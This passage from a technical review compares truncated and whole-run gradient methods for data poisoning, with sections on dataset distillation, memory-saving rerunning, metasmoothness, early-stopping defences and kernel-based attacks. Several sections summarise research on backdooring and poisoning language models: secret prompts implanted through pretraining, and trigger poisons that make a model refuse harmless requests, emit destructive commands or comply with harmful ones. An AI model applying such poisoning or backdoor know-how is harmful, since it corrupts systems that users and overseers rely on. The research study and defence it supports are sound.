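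Researchers in dataset distillation have tested unrolling much larger shares of a training run. Their models train only on artificial images, and the runs are short enough to differentiate through completely.

*Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* condenses CIFAR-10 into 100 images and compares several ways of differentiating through a 120-step training run. Differentiating through only the last part of the run improved the images faster at first, but using all 120 steps gave higher final accuracy, so the early steps contained information that the truncated version missed. The full gradients were also much less stable, which the paper attributes to negative curvature.

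Differentiating through a short window of training steps, placed at random, did better than either. The method trains a model up to a random point, measures the loss there, and differentiates through only the last steps before that point. This is a short look-ahead like MetaPoison's, except that the model has trained on the optimised images from the start. Randomness alone doesn't explain the gain, because differentiating through whole runs of random length did worse than always using the full 120 steps.

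The window still had to cover enough of the run. In a 200-step run, windows of 60 and 100 steps gave similar accuracy, and the paper settles on roughly a third of the run as a good compromise. A 40-step window worked about equally well for runs of 80 to 200 steps, but accuracy was lower at 300 steps, where the window covered only 13% of the run.

Li, Gou and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Random* that the best window also depends on how far the distillation has progressed. They divided the process into three stages and restricted the window to the first or second half of the model's training run. Early in distillation, choosing the first half raised accuracy by an average of 2.9%. In the middle stage the choice made little difference, and late in distillation the second half was better by 1.8%.

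Li and colleagues then made the window ten steps longer or shorter. A longer window improved accuracy by 2.5% early in distillation, but changing the length later made less than 0.2% difference, so an experiment that varied it only in the later stages would have missed the effect. They also let the window's length adapt to how quickly the gradients were changing. Allowing it to vary by up to 20 steps in either direction raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.0%, but memory use rose from 5.3 to 9.2 gigabytes, and most of the gain came from the first ten steps of variation. Because the window could shrink as well as grow, the gain reflects how the steps were distributed over distillation as well as how many were used.

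Avoiding truncation doesn't guarantee a better result. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (2022) warns that truncation can produce highly biased gradients, and replaces the unrolled run with a simpler approximation of training. On the 100-image CIFAR-10 task, its images gave 63.5% accuracy when *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* re-evaluated them on a standard network, compared with 69.4% for the random-window method. The approximation introduces its own errors, which may be worse than the bias it removes.

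A third of the run, the share that works for distillation, would be about 27,000 steps for a MetaPoison victim. That is over 2,000 times the longest look-ahead that Huang's team tried, but the same share may not apply to poisoning. In the quadratic examples, the horizon an attacker needs depends on how slowly displacements fade in the directions that affect the target. A few dozen steps could be enough even for a run of 80,000 if those directions are fairly sharp, but the attacker would need thousands if they are nearly flat.

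## What is gained by differentiating through the whole training run?

Differentiating through the whole training run of a deep network was long impractical because naive unrolling needed too much memory and the gradients were often useless even when they could be computed. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues found ways around both problems and used the resulting gradients to poison CIFAR-10.

### Rerunning training to save memory

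REPLAY, a memory-saving algorithm designed by Engstrom's team, extends the checkpointing described earlier by saving and rerunning ever shorter stretches of the run. A rerun must reproduce the original exactly, so the program fixes the batch order, the random crops and flips, and any other source of randomness.

A run of seven steps, from starting weights $\theta_0$ to final weights $\theta_7$, shows how this works:

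1. Train to the end, saving $\theta_0$, $\theta_4$, $\theta_6$ and $\theta_7$.
2. Differentiate through the seventh step, which starts from $\theta_6$, then delete $\theta_6$ and $\theta_7$.
3. Rerun one step from $\theta_4$ to recover $\theta_5$, and differentiate through the sixth and fifth steps.
4. Rerun three steps from $\theta_0$, saving $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$, and differentiate through the fourth and third steps.
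5. Rerun one step from $\theta_0$ to recover $\theta_1$, and differentiate through the second and first steps.

This takes 12 training steps instead of seven, and the program never holds more than four of the eight sets of weights. In general, it divides the run into $k$ segments, saves the weights at the start of each, and then divides the last segment in the same way, until the segments are short enough to store completely. The saved weights form a tree with about $\log_k T$ levels. The program stores at most $k \log_k T$ sets of weights at once, and the reruns add up to at most $\log_k T$ extra training runs.

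The attacker can choose $k$ to trade memory against time. In the earlier example of 80,000 steps and one gigabyte of weights, REPLAY with $k = 44$ needs at most 132 gigabytes and three extra runs. With $k = 2$, it needs at most 34 gigabytes but up to 17 extra runs.

Computing time is still a problem. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that differentiating through a training step takes two to three times as many operations as the step's backward pass, and the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training doesn't support it. By the rough count used earlier for MetaPoison, 60 updates, each differentiating through one surrogate's 200-epoch run, would take about 60,000 epochs with $k = 44$, nearly seven times as many as the whole MetaPoison attack.

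### Why exact gradients of ordinary training often fail

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally didn't help with optimisation. They traced the problem to the abrupt changes in the final loss described earlier.

They call a training procedure metasmooth if the slope of the final loss changes slowly as the training data changes. Let $f(z)$ be the final loss after training on data $z$, let $v$ be a random direction in which to change the data, and let $h$ be a small number. The slope in that direction is approximately

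$$\Delta(z) = \frac{f(z + hv) - f(z)}{h},$$

and they measure how fast it changes by

$$S = \left|\frac{\Delta(z + hv) - \Delta(z)}{h}\right|.$$

A small $S$ means the surface is smooth in that direction. Computing $S$ takes three training runs and no metagradients, so numerical errors in REPLAY can't affect the answer.

Because it is hard to say whether a particular value of $S$ is large, the team also defined a score between −1 and 1 that depends on the trained weights. Again they train three models, on $z$, $z + hv$ and $z + 2hv$. For weight $i$, let $s_i$ be the sign of its change from the first model to the second, $s_i'$ the sign of its change from the second to the third, and $d_i$ the size of its total change from the first to the third. The score is

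$$\hat{S} = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, s_i\, s_i'}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

A weight counts positively if it moved in the same direction both times and negatively if it reversed. If all the weights respond steadily to the change in the data, the score is 1. Three unrelated models would score about zero on average.

Engstrom and colleagues used this score to compare ways of training ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Standard procedures were not metasmooth. The changes that they made to improve this included:

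- adjusting the batch size and making the network wider;
- moving batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values across each batch, from after the activation function to before it;
- scaling down the network's final outputs;
- replacing max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, with average pooling.

For models trained with Adam, they added a small constant inside the square root that Adam divides its updates by, and chose the constant together with the learning rate.

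The smoother procedures lost little accuracy, and the score strongly predicted how far metagradients could raise the validation loss. But the score covers only one random direction from one starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that gradients will stay useful as the poisons change.

Attackers face a further drawback because they can't alter the victim's training the way Engstrom et al. could alter a surrogate's. The gradient is exact for the smoothed procedure but only approximate for the ordinary one that the victim probably uses.

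Smoothness also limited the horizon in the team's largest experiments, which chose training data for models with up to two billion parameters. The researchers gave every example a little extra weight at a single late step and followed the effect from there, rather than adding up the example's effects over the whole run. For a model that matches images with text, they chose step 2,800 of 3,125, partly to maximise metasmoothness. For a language model, they used a step 150 steps before the end.

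Even these shorter horizons were useful. The language model scored 0.8 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 1.5 higher on another with the selected data than with data chosen by LESS, a method that ranks examples by gradient alignment. But Engstrom and colleagues also revised their selection repeatedly, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Poisoning CIFAR-10 through complete runs

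Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through the whole training run in their indiscriminate poisoning experiment. They trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which the attacker could replace 1,000 (2.5%), and set aside another 10,000 for validation.

The poisons began as ordinary training images. In each round, the team trained a new network from random starting weights on a newly shuffled training set containing the current poisons. They measured the loss on a random batch of validation images, used REPLAY to differentiate that loss with respect to the poisons, and moved every poison value a fixed distance in the direction that raised the loss. Pixels could take any valid value. The attack also optimised the labels, which could spread their probability over several classes.

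Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. Gradient Cancelling, the best earlier attack, lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same conditions. The larger drop originally reported for it came from poisons that were not required to be valid images.

The team then used the poisons on a standard version of the training procedure, without the smoothing changes. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 70% of the damage carried over. An attacker can therefore optimise against a smoothed surrogate and still seriously harm an ordinary model, at least when the two procedures are otherwise similar.

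These results also weaken Huang's argument that exact gradients overfit to the surrogate. The accuracy in each round comes from a network the attacker had not yet used to optimise the poisons, and it still fell to 78%. Whole-run poisons failed to transfer in the replication by Huang's team, where the surrogate always had the same starting weights. Drawing new starting weights in every round appears to solve that problem without shortening the horizon.

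The experiment doesn't measure how much of the damage came from the long horizon, because Gradient Cancelling isn't a truncated attack. It first picks a set of inaccurate weights close to those of a clean model. It then looks for poisons that bring the training gradient at those weights close to zero, so a model that reached them would stay there. It doesn't ensure that a victim starting from random weights will reach them. The comparison therefore suggests that following the training path works better than ignoring it, but doesn't show how much of the path an attacker has to follow.

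To isolate the effect of the horizon, the researchers would have had to repeat their attack with gradients through two, 100 or 1,000 steps while keeping the budget, the freedom to change images and labels, and the smoothed training the same.

The run was also short, at 12 epochs according to the main text or 18 according to the table of settings. With 250 images per batch, that is 1,920 or 2,880 steps, while MetaPoison's victim models train for 80,000 steps. Step counts exaggerate the difference because this run used momentum and a higher learning rate, so each step could move the weights further. But no comparable attack has computed exact gradients through a run as long as MetaPoison's.

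### Why MetaPoison's result is not a fair comparison

MetaPoison is an obvious short-horizon comparison because Huang and colleagues also tried it as an indiscriminate attack. They replaced the loss on one target with the average loss on a random batch of held-out images. In their reply to the referees, they reported that the attack raised error by 8 percentage points with a 5% budget, and by 15 points when it concentrated on a single class, birds. The published paper gives the general increase as only a few percentage points.

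| | MetaPoison | Whole-run attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added error | 8 points | 14 points |
| Poison budget | 5% | 2.5% |
| Pixel changes | At most 8 on a scale of 255, plus a slight colour shift | Any valid image |
| Labels | Correct | Optimised by the attacker |
| Victim's training | 80,000 steps | 1,920 or 2,880 steps |
| Steps differentiated | 2 | All |

The whole-run attack added more than three times as much error for each percentage point of its budget. But it had a large advantage because it could turn an image into anything and give it a false label, while the short-horizon attack had to leave images looking normal. The victim models also differed. A ResNet20 in Huang and colleagues' training curves levelled off at about 80% accuracy, so their models may have had much more error to begin with. The figures could be consistent with a large benefit from the longer horizon or with none.

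A short look-ahead may be particularly bad at indiscriminate attacks because held-out images resemble the clean training images. A weight change that sharply raises the loss on one set will usually raise it on the other, and the next clean batches will push the weights back. A two-step look-ahead ends before most of that correction happens. A targeted attack only has to change the prediction for one image, which the clean data may constrain much less. This would fit MetaPoison's weak indiscriminate results, but so does Huang and colleagues' simpler explanation that a loss covering many images places many constraints on the poisons.

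Whole-run gradients have a clearer success in learning-rate tuning. Engstrom and colleagues started from a constant learning rate and adjusted the schedule 50 times, using gradients through complete CIFAR-10 runs. The final schedule matched the best one from a search over hundreds of combinations. They didn't run a short-horizon tuner on the same task, but their method avoided the learning-rate collapse that Wu and colleagues saw with five-step look-aheads.

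### Complete runs in other attacks

Attackers can differentiate through the whole training run of a small model without special methods. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* attacks models that predict a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. Its surrogates are linear models and networks with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 neurons. The researchers differentiated through 30 to 100 training steps, depending on the dataset, and trained the victims for the same number of steps. The attack therefore covers the victims' whole training run, although the paper describes this as truncating the inner problem. Every step also used the full training set, so every poison affected every step.

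The attack balances damage against the risk of detection by rewarding poisons that lie close to the predictions of a clean model. The researchers tested it with up to 45% poisoned data against three defences that discard or discount unusual examples. When the attack put most weight on avoiding detection, most of these defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all, even though the attack wasn't designed against any particular defence. This shows a strong attack exposing weak defences, but the researchers compared different degrees of stealth and not different horizons, so the stealth objective may explain the result.

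Work on language models has so far used exact whole-run gradients mainly to steer training. Thrush and colleagues, who ran the comparison of 1, 8 and 96 steps described earlier, also used these gradients to write training text that encoded a QR code in a model's weights. *Winter Soldier* (2025), an attack on language-model pre-training, uses gradient matching instead. To teach a model a secret prompt and response without including them in the training data, it optimises other text to produce a gradient similar to the one the secret pair would produce.

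An attacker can also measure the effect of complete runs without differentiating them. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Each poison paired a trigger with an unwanted response, and the attacker chose two to nine of these poisons from a pool of 800 or 900. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on that choice.

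One method fine-tunes the model on several hundred random sets of poisons, records how well each set works, and trains a small text model to predict the results. The attacker uses these predictions to search millions of other sets, tests the most promising ones with real fine-tuning runs, and adds the results to the predictor's training data. With 1,500 runs, this method reached an average success rate of 77%. With the same number of runs, ranking poisons by their estimated individual effects and testing the best-ranked sets reached 56%.

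Interactions between poisons explain part of the difference, and even perfect estimates of individual effects would miss them. In one test, a set of four poisons built up one at a time succeeded 76% of the time. The four poisons that were strongest individually succeeded 49% of the time, and four copies of the single strongest poison never succeeded. A metagradient accounts for the other poisons because the surrogate trains on the whole set. But it predicts the effect of small changes, and replacing one text with another is a large change.

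Every training label in this method comes from a finished run, so the labels have no truncation bias. The runs can still be shorter than the victim's. Muhamed and colleagues trained a predictor on 50-epoch runs with little clean data and used it to choose larger poison sets for 100-epoch runs with more clean data. After about ten test runs at full scale, the chosen sets succeeded 80%, 69% and 58% of the time on the three tasks, while random sets averaged 20%, 29% and 34%. Complete short runs can therefore help choose poison sets for longer runs, although the longer runs here were only twice as long.

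### Approximations between two steps and all of them

Implicit differentiation, the method that Biggio and colleagues used on simple classifiers, skips the training path altogether. If the weights have settled at a minimum and training continued there indefinitely, the effects of all the repeated pushes would add up to

$$\alpha \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha H)^j = H^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the curvature matrix at the minimum. The attacker's gradient is then

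$$\nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}} = -\big(\nabla_{X_p} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}.$$

This needs only the final weights, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that its guarantees don't hold when the loss isn't convex, and that large models require a rough approximation of $H^{-1}$. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) builds such an approximation from small blocks of the curvature matrix and applies it to indiscriminate attacks on small image classifiers, in which a second network generates the poisons from random noise.

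Implicit differentiation's remaining bias is the opposite of MetaPoison's, because it assumes that flat directions have had unlimited time to respond. In the earlier two-direction example, this hardly matters after 80,000 steps. But if the victim stops training after 2,000 steps, a push in the flat direction is worth only 0.18, while implicit differentiation still assigns it a value of 1. The resulting poison is 18% weaker than the best one. The two-step poison is less than 2% weaker, because the flat direction has little effect in such a short run.

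Muhamed and colleagues' baselines include a rough test of these two extremes. One ranks poisons by the dot product of their gradients with the attacker's, which amounts to looking one step ahead. Another uses influence functions, a form of implicit differentiation. With ten test runs each, the sets they chose succeeded as follows:

| Task | Gradient dot product | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
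| Refuse harmless requests | 19% | 38% |
| Output a destructive command | 58% | 52% |
| Agree to harmful requests | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 26% | 30% |

The longer horizon did much better on one task and slightly worse on another. Both methods ignore interactions between poisons, and this omission may hide any consistent difference.

Another option is to truncate the backward pass at a random point and correct for it. Let $c_j$ be the term of the full gradient that belongs to the $j$-th step from the end. The attacker draws a random length $K$, computes the last $K$ terms, and divides each by the probability $q_j$ that a draw reaches that far back:

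$$\hat g = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{c_j}{q_j}, \qquad q_j = P(K \ge j).$$

Averaged over many draws, this estimate equals the full gradient, so it has no truncation bias, but individual draws are noisy. If only one draw in 100 reaches the first part of training, the terms from that part are missing from 99 draws and multiplied by 100 in the other. The flat direction in the example gets its value from thousands of steps, so most short draws would miss most of it. The attacker still has to train every surrogate to the end.

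Persistent evolution strategies avoid the bias without backpropagating through the training run. The attacker trains many models, each on poisons with small random changes, and pauses at intervals to compare their losses. Training then resumes with new random changes. The method relates each loss to all the changes made to that model's poisons so far, so its gradient estimate includes effects that take thousands of steps to appear.

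If the attacker updates the poisons at each pause, some error remains because the models have partly trained on outdated poisons. The random changes also smooth over fine detail in the loss surface. The larger difficulty is the number of pixel values to set, which also limits ordinary evolution strategies.

Differentiating through long segments looks more practical. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) does this to decide how much weight to give each training example. They train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, on about 155,000 human preferences of mixed quality. Their algorithm trains for one segment, measures the loss on a small set of trusted examples, differentiates through that segment, and updates the weighting. The next segment continues from the current model, and after the last one the algorithm resets the model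 to its starting point.

Driss and colleagues treated the training run as one segment or split it into 10 or 20, depending on the experiment. With 20 segments, each update takes a twentieth of the computation needed for the whole run. On science, mathematics and coding questions, the method lowered test loss by 15% compared with equal weights, to 0.578. The best method that kept or discarded whole examples reached 0.619. Driss and colleagues found that cutting the run into segments of only a few steps "significantly harms" performance, and suggest that this may explain some earlier failures of similar methods. This is direct evidence that a very short horizon can hurt the choice of training data, although here the data was meant to help the model rather than poison it.

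A segment is still a short look-ahead, because the attacker ignores what happens after it. But a segment that covers a twentieth of a MetaPoison victim's run is 4,000 steps long, 2,000 times MetaPoison's look-ahead. In the two-direction example, a 4,000-step look-ahead produces a poison 11% weaker than the best one, compared with 29% for a two-step look-ahead. The surrogate also trains from the beginning on recent, though not necessarily current, versions of the attacker's data, whereas MetaPoison's surrogates advance on clean data.

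An attacker could combine such segments with MetaPoison's ensemble. By the earlier count, 60 updates on 24 surrogates, each through a ten-epoch segment, would take 28,800 epochs, not counting any reruns to save memory. That is about three times MetaPoison's computation and a twentieth of what whole-run gradients would need for the same ensemble.

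## Does a short look-ahead weaken attacks on early stopping?

Early stopping means ending training before the model has fitted its training data as closely as it could. People mostly use it to prevent overfitting, but it also gives poisons less time to work. In one version, validation stopping, the victim measures accuracy on held-back images during training, and either stops when accuracy levels off or keeps the model that scored best. This loses little or no accuracy, and many victims do it for reasons unrelated to attacks. In the other, a fixed early stop, the victim ends training at a chosen epoch while accuracy is still rising. This reduces the model's exposure to poisons but leaves it less accurate.

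Validation stopping counters an indiscriminate attack if the validation images are clean, because a victim who keeps the best-scoring model avoids the worst of the damage. A targeted attack leaves validation accuracy almost unchanged, so the validation curve doesn't show when the poisons take effect. Stopping at a fixed early step might end training before then, but as Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, a defender who doesn't know about the attack has no good way to decide how early to stop.

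MetaPoison may do badly when training is stopped early, because it relies on small nudges building up over a long run. An attacker who looked further ahead might have found poisons that work sooner.

But stopping early also makes the victim's run more like the one the attacker optimised for. If a MetaPoison victim stops at epoch 50 instead of epoch 200, the surrogates' 24 epochs cover about half of the run instead of an eighth. The victim also stops before its first learning-rate cut, so it trains at the surrogates' learning rate throughout. Fewer training steps follow each change that the poison makes to the weights, so a two-step look-ahead leaves out less of what happens afterwards.

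### Stopping the quadratic example early

The example with one sharp and one flat direction supports the second argument, at least for very early stops. After 100 steps, a unit push in the sharp direction has reached its full value of 1, but a unit push in the flat direction has reached only 0.01. The two-step poison puts nearly all of its push into the sharp direction, so it lowers the adversarial loss by 1.00. The poison optimised for all 80,000 steps splits its push evenly between the two directions and lowers the loss by only 0.71, because the push in the flat direction has had almost no time to take effect.

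| Victim stops after | Two-step poison | Full-run poison | Best poison for that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| 20,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 80,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The full-run poison becomes stronger than the two-step poison at about 5,400 steps. This happens earlier if the flat direction matters more to the attacker. If the attacker's gradient in that direction is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the full-run poison is stronger from about 960 steps, although at 100 steps it is still only a fifth as strong as the two-step poison.

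Stopping at 100 steps reduces the effect of the strongest possible attack from 1.41 to 1.00. An evaluator who tested this defence with the two-step poison would find that it did nothing, because that poison's effect is 1.00 with or without it. The short look-ahead therefore makes early stopping look weaker than it is, which is the opposite of the original worry. The two-step poison still correctly measures the remaining danger, because no poison can do better than 1.00 at step 100.

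When training stops at 20,000 steps, the two-step poison again makes the defence look useless, although stopping there weakens the strongest attack by about 7%. This time the two-step poison also understates the remaining danger, at 1.00 instead of 1.32. Early stopping has little to do with that error, since the two-step poison understates the danger by a similar amount when the victim trains to the end.

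In a real network, the outcome therefore depends on how long the victim trains compared with how long useful displacements take to build up. The example doesn't determine either duration.

### How MetaPoison's victims change during training

Huang and colleagues also tracked validation accuracy in the experiment described earlier, which had 72 victims at each of three poison levels. Accuracy levelled off after roughly 20,000 steps, or 50 epochs, and the curves looked the same at all three levels. By then, the models had also fitted their training images almost perfectly. A victim who used validation stopping would therefore skip the last three-quarters of the training run but see no sign of the attack.

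The adversarial loss started at about the same level in all the models and then split into three bands:

| Poison budget | Adversarial loss where it levels off | Result for the target bird |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 12 | Classified correctly |
| 0.5% | About 0 | Misclassified by some models |
| 5% | About −6 | Misclassified by nearly all models |

Early stopping would help only if much of this separation happened after step 20,000. Huang and colleagues write that the losses drift apart during training and then plateau, but they don't say at which step the plateau begins or give any values for step 20,000. They describe the loss of the 0.5% models as falling slightly and then hovering around zero "for the remainder of training", which suggests that at least this band forms fairly early.

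Another of their observations suggests slower change. For a successful attack with 50 poisons, they plotted the victim's internal representation of the target at several epochs. The target moved steadily from its own class towards the poisons' class, up to the last epoch. If that is typical of small budgets, stopping at epoch 50 might end training before the target crossed the boundary.

The loss also fluctuated a lot, both from step to step and between models. For a 0.5% attack, whose loss was near zero, the step at which the victim stops could therefore decide whether the attack succeeds. Changing the stopping point might alter the result for an individual model without changing the average success rate much.

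Gradient matching, a targeted attack with a very short horizon, usually succeeded in fewer training steps than MetaPoison's victims take to level off. This is indirect evidence that such an attack doesn't need a long run, but it doesn't test early stopping, because the gradient matching runs were complete, with all their learning-rate cuts. The poisons may still need some time to work. Geiping and colleagues found that in the first phase of training, the training gradient was aligned with the adversarial gradient even in the clean model, so a stop in that phase would come before much of the difference between the clean and poisoned models had built up.

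### Language models often learn poisons late

Wallace and colleagues tested a truncated attack against validation stopping more directly. They adapted MetaPoison's approach to text, looking one training step ahead from an ensemble of clean models stopped at different epochs. They wanted to make a sentiment classifier label negative sentences as positive whenever the sentences mentioned a particular James Bond film. The poisons never mentioned the film, which makes them hard to find by searching.

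The victim models were pretrained language models, fine-tuned on about 67,000 examples until validation accuracy peaked. With only 50 poisons in the training set, 49% of the test sentences that named the film were classified as positive. Ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. So poisons optimised with a one-step horizon can still work when validation accuracy determines when training stops, though the experiment doesn't show how much better a longer horizon would have done.

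Wallace and colleagues also tracked an attack's success during training. It rose gradually, while validation accuracy rose much faster and then levelled off, so stopping earlier than usual gave moderate protection but lost some accuracy. However, instead of the optimised poisons, this test used hand-written sentences that named the film. The curve therefore shows that a model can learn a poison more slowly than its main task even when the attacker has not looked ahead.

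*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found a larger gap of the same kind. Its attack uses mislabelled examples containing a trigger phrase and doesn't unroll any training steps. The table compares the usual ten epochs of training with two ways of limiting how much the model learns.

| Training | Effectiveness of the poisons | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten epochs | 92.8% | – |
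| Two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

A slow displacement grows with the learning rate times the number of steps, so lowering the learning rate resembles early stopping. In this test, it left the poisons more effective than early stopping did and reduced accuracy more. The paper attributes the slow learning to the poisons being outliers, which take a model longer to fit than ordinary examples.

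In contrastive learning, where a model learns to represent images without labels, *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) similarly reports that shorter pre-training reduced the success of its attack but also made the resulting classifiers less accurate.

If early stopping also works against poisons made without unrolling, its success against a truncated attack doesn't prove that truncation caused the attack to fail. To show that, a researcher would need a longer-horizon attack that still works under the same early stopping.

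### Two attacks can swap places when the victim stops early

The most systematic measurements come from indiscriminate attacks that alter every training image. Data owners can use these attacks to make their images useless for training, so researchers often call the altered images "unlearnable examples". Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained ResNet-18 models for 100 epochs on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They recorded each model's final test accuracy and its highest test accuracy at any epoch. The highest accuracy slightly overstates what a defender could achieve by stopping early, because the best epoch is chosen using the test images.

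Some of the results are below. Low accuracy is good for the attacker.

| Poison | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, 250 pixel updates | 8% | 57% |
| Error-maximising, 100 pixel updates | 12% | 45% |
| Error-minimising, separate for each image | 33% | 34% |
| Four random colour patches per class | 11% | 25% |

An error-maximising poison changes each image so that a trained model misclassifies it. An error-minimising poison makes each image so easy to fit that the model learns little from its real content. The error-maximising poison with 250 updates looks very damaging at the end of training, but a victim who stopped at epoch 8 would have a model with 57% accuracy. The error-minimising poison is much weaker at the end of training, but it does more damage to a victim who stops when accuracy is highest.

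This is the same kind of reversal as in the quadratic example, but the horizon didn't cause it, because the error-maximising attack doesn't simulate future training. It computes its changes on a fixed model that has already finished training on clean images. Its updates are changes to the pixels, not training steps. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also used a different surrogate for the 100-update poison, so the difference between the first two rows may not come from the number of updates.

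Of the 25 poisons, those that reduced the training loss fastest tended to leave the lowest peak accuracy. The random colour patches were among the best, although no one had optimised them. A poison therefore resists early stopping by working quickly, which doesn't require the attacker to look far ahead.

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) explains that models learn both the real content of the images and the added patterns in the early epochs, but only the patterns later. Its defence therefore adjusts each layer's learning rate when the model starts to rely on the patterns. Stopping early is a simpler way to keep what the model has learned from the real images.

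Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained their victim models with a single learning-rate schedule, and other schedules can give higher accuracy. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) tried initial learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.0001 and kept the best accuracy from any epoch. Peak accuracy was then much higher for every poison tested, and exceeded 60% for some. Testing at one learning rate can therefore understate how well early stopping works, whatever the attack.

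### Choosing a horizon to match the stopping point

Yuan and Wu's *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2021) comes closest to directly comparing horizons under early stopping. Their attack is also indiscriminate and can alter every training image, but it treats the length of training as a setting, $t$, that the attacker chooses. They varied $t$ from a single step to infinity without unrolling any training steps.

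This is possible because very wide networks behave simply during training. If such a network trains by gradient descent on squared error, its average prediction after $t$ steps has a formula:

$$\hat Y_v(t) = G_v\, G^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\alpha G t}\right) Y.$$

$Y$ contains the training labels and $\hat Y_v$ the predictions for a set of validation images. $G$ contains the similarity between each pair of training images, and $G_v$ the similarity between each validation image and each training image. Both use the neural tangent kernel for this type of network, a function that stays fixed throughout training when the network is infinitely wide. The attacker computes $G$ and $G_v$ with the altered images, differentiates the validation loss with respect to the pixels of those images, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

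The factor in brackets has the same effect as $1-(1-\alpha h)^n$ in the quadratic example. The network learns patterns in the labels that correspond to large eigenvalues of $G$ almost at once, but takes many steps to learn those with small eigenvalues. An attacker who uses a small $t$ therefore concentrates on what the network learns first, while one who uses an infinite $t$ assumes that the network has learned everything, as in implicit differentiation.

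Yuan and Wu tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of at most 8. The table shows the victims' test accuracy for different values of $t$. The surrogate was fully connected for the first victim and convolutional for the others.

| Victim | Clean data | $t=1$ | $t=8$ | $t=64$ | $t=512$ | $t=4{,}096$ | $t=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 50% | 36% | 35% | 33% | 26% | 21% | 44% |
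| Small convolutional network | 78% | 41% | 41% | 42% | 48% | 48% | 66% |
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 35% | 33% | 35% | 45% | 53% | 81% |

The first two victims used early stopping. For ResNet-18, the supplement lists a 200-epoch schedule and doesn't mention a stop.

Longer horizons, up to $t=4{,}096$, made the attack much more effective against the fully connected network. The shortest horizons worked about as well as any against the convolutional networks, and longer ones did worse. An infinite horizon was the worst choice in every row. Yuan and Wu suggest that convolutional networks need a smaller $t$ because they learn from images more efficiently.

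In simulated training of the fully connected surrogate, the infinite-horizon attack did more damage than the other attacks after about a million steps, but validation stopping would have ended training long before that. Yuan and Wu also varied the length of the simulated victim's training, and found that attacks with a small $t$ worked better on briefly trained victims and attacks with a large $t$ on longer-trained ones. This is good evidence that an attacker should match the horizon to the victim's stopping point, and that too long a horizon can weaken an attack as much as too short a one.

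The results don't carry over directly to MetaPoison. Even at $t=1$, the attack simulates training from the beginning with the poisons present, whereas MetaPoison starts from surrogates trained on clean data. Also, $t$ doesn't correspond to a number of the victim's batches, because the formula assumes that every step uses all of the surrogate's training images. The results also depend on the surrogate. When Yuan and Wu attacked ResNet-18 using the fully connected surrogate, ResNet-18's accuracy stayed between 37% and 40% for every $t$ from 1 to 4,096.

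Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found that several newer attacks of this type, including error-minimising poisons, outperform Yuan and Wu's. This result affects how much damage a defender should expect, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between horizons within one attack.

### Attacks that allow for several stopping points

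No published study seems to compare truncated and full-run versions of the same attack against victims that stop early, and for targeted attacks there is no counterpart to Yuan and Wu's experiment. The available evidence gives little reason to think that short look-aheads make early stopping look stronger than it is, and for very early stops it suggests the opposite. The answer is less clear for validation stopping, because 20,000 steps may be long enough for slow displacements to build up.

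A comparison would also have to give the full-run attacker a fair chance. An attacker who differentiates through the whole run and measures the adversarial loss only at the end has no reason to make the poisons work any earlier. That is easy to change. The attacker can measure the loss at several possible stopping points, $n_1$ to $n_m$, and minimise the average:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta_{n_i}\big).$$

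The backward pass already goes through the weights at each of these points, so each point adds only one extra gradient of the adversarial loss.

In the quadratic example, suppose the attacker gives equal weight to stopping at 100 steps and at 80,000. The resulting poison has an effect of 0.90 at 100 steps, about 10% below the best possible for that stop, and 1.34 at 80,000 steps, about 5% below the best possible. With this poison, the full-run attacker would still have slightly less effect at 100 steps than the two-step poison, but would no longer have to guess when the victim will stop.

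## Does it weaken attacks on defences that train further on clean data?

Poisoning researchers use "fine-tuning" in two ways. In some experiments, the victim fine-tunes a clean model on data that contains poisons. In others, the victim fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean data as a defence, to try to remove the effect of the poisons. Short look-aheads work well in the first case, but in the second they could make the defence look much more effective than it is.

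### When the poisons are in the fine-tuning data

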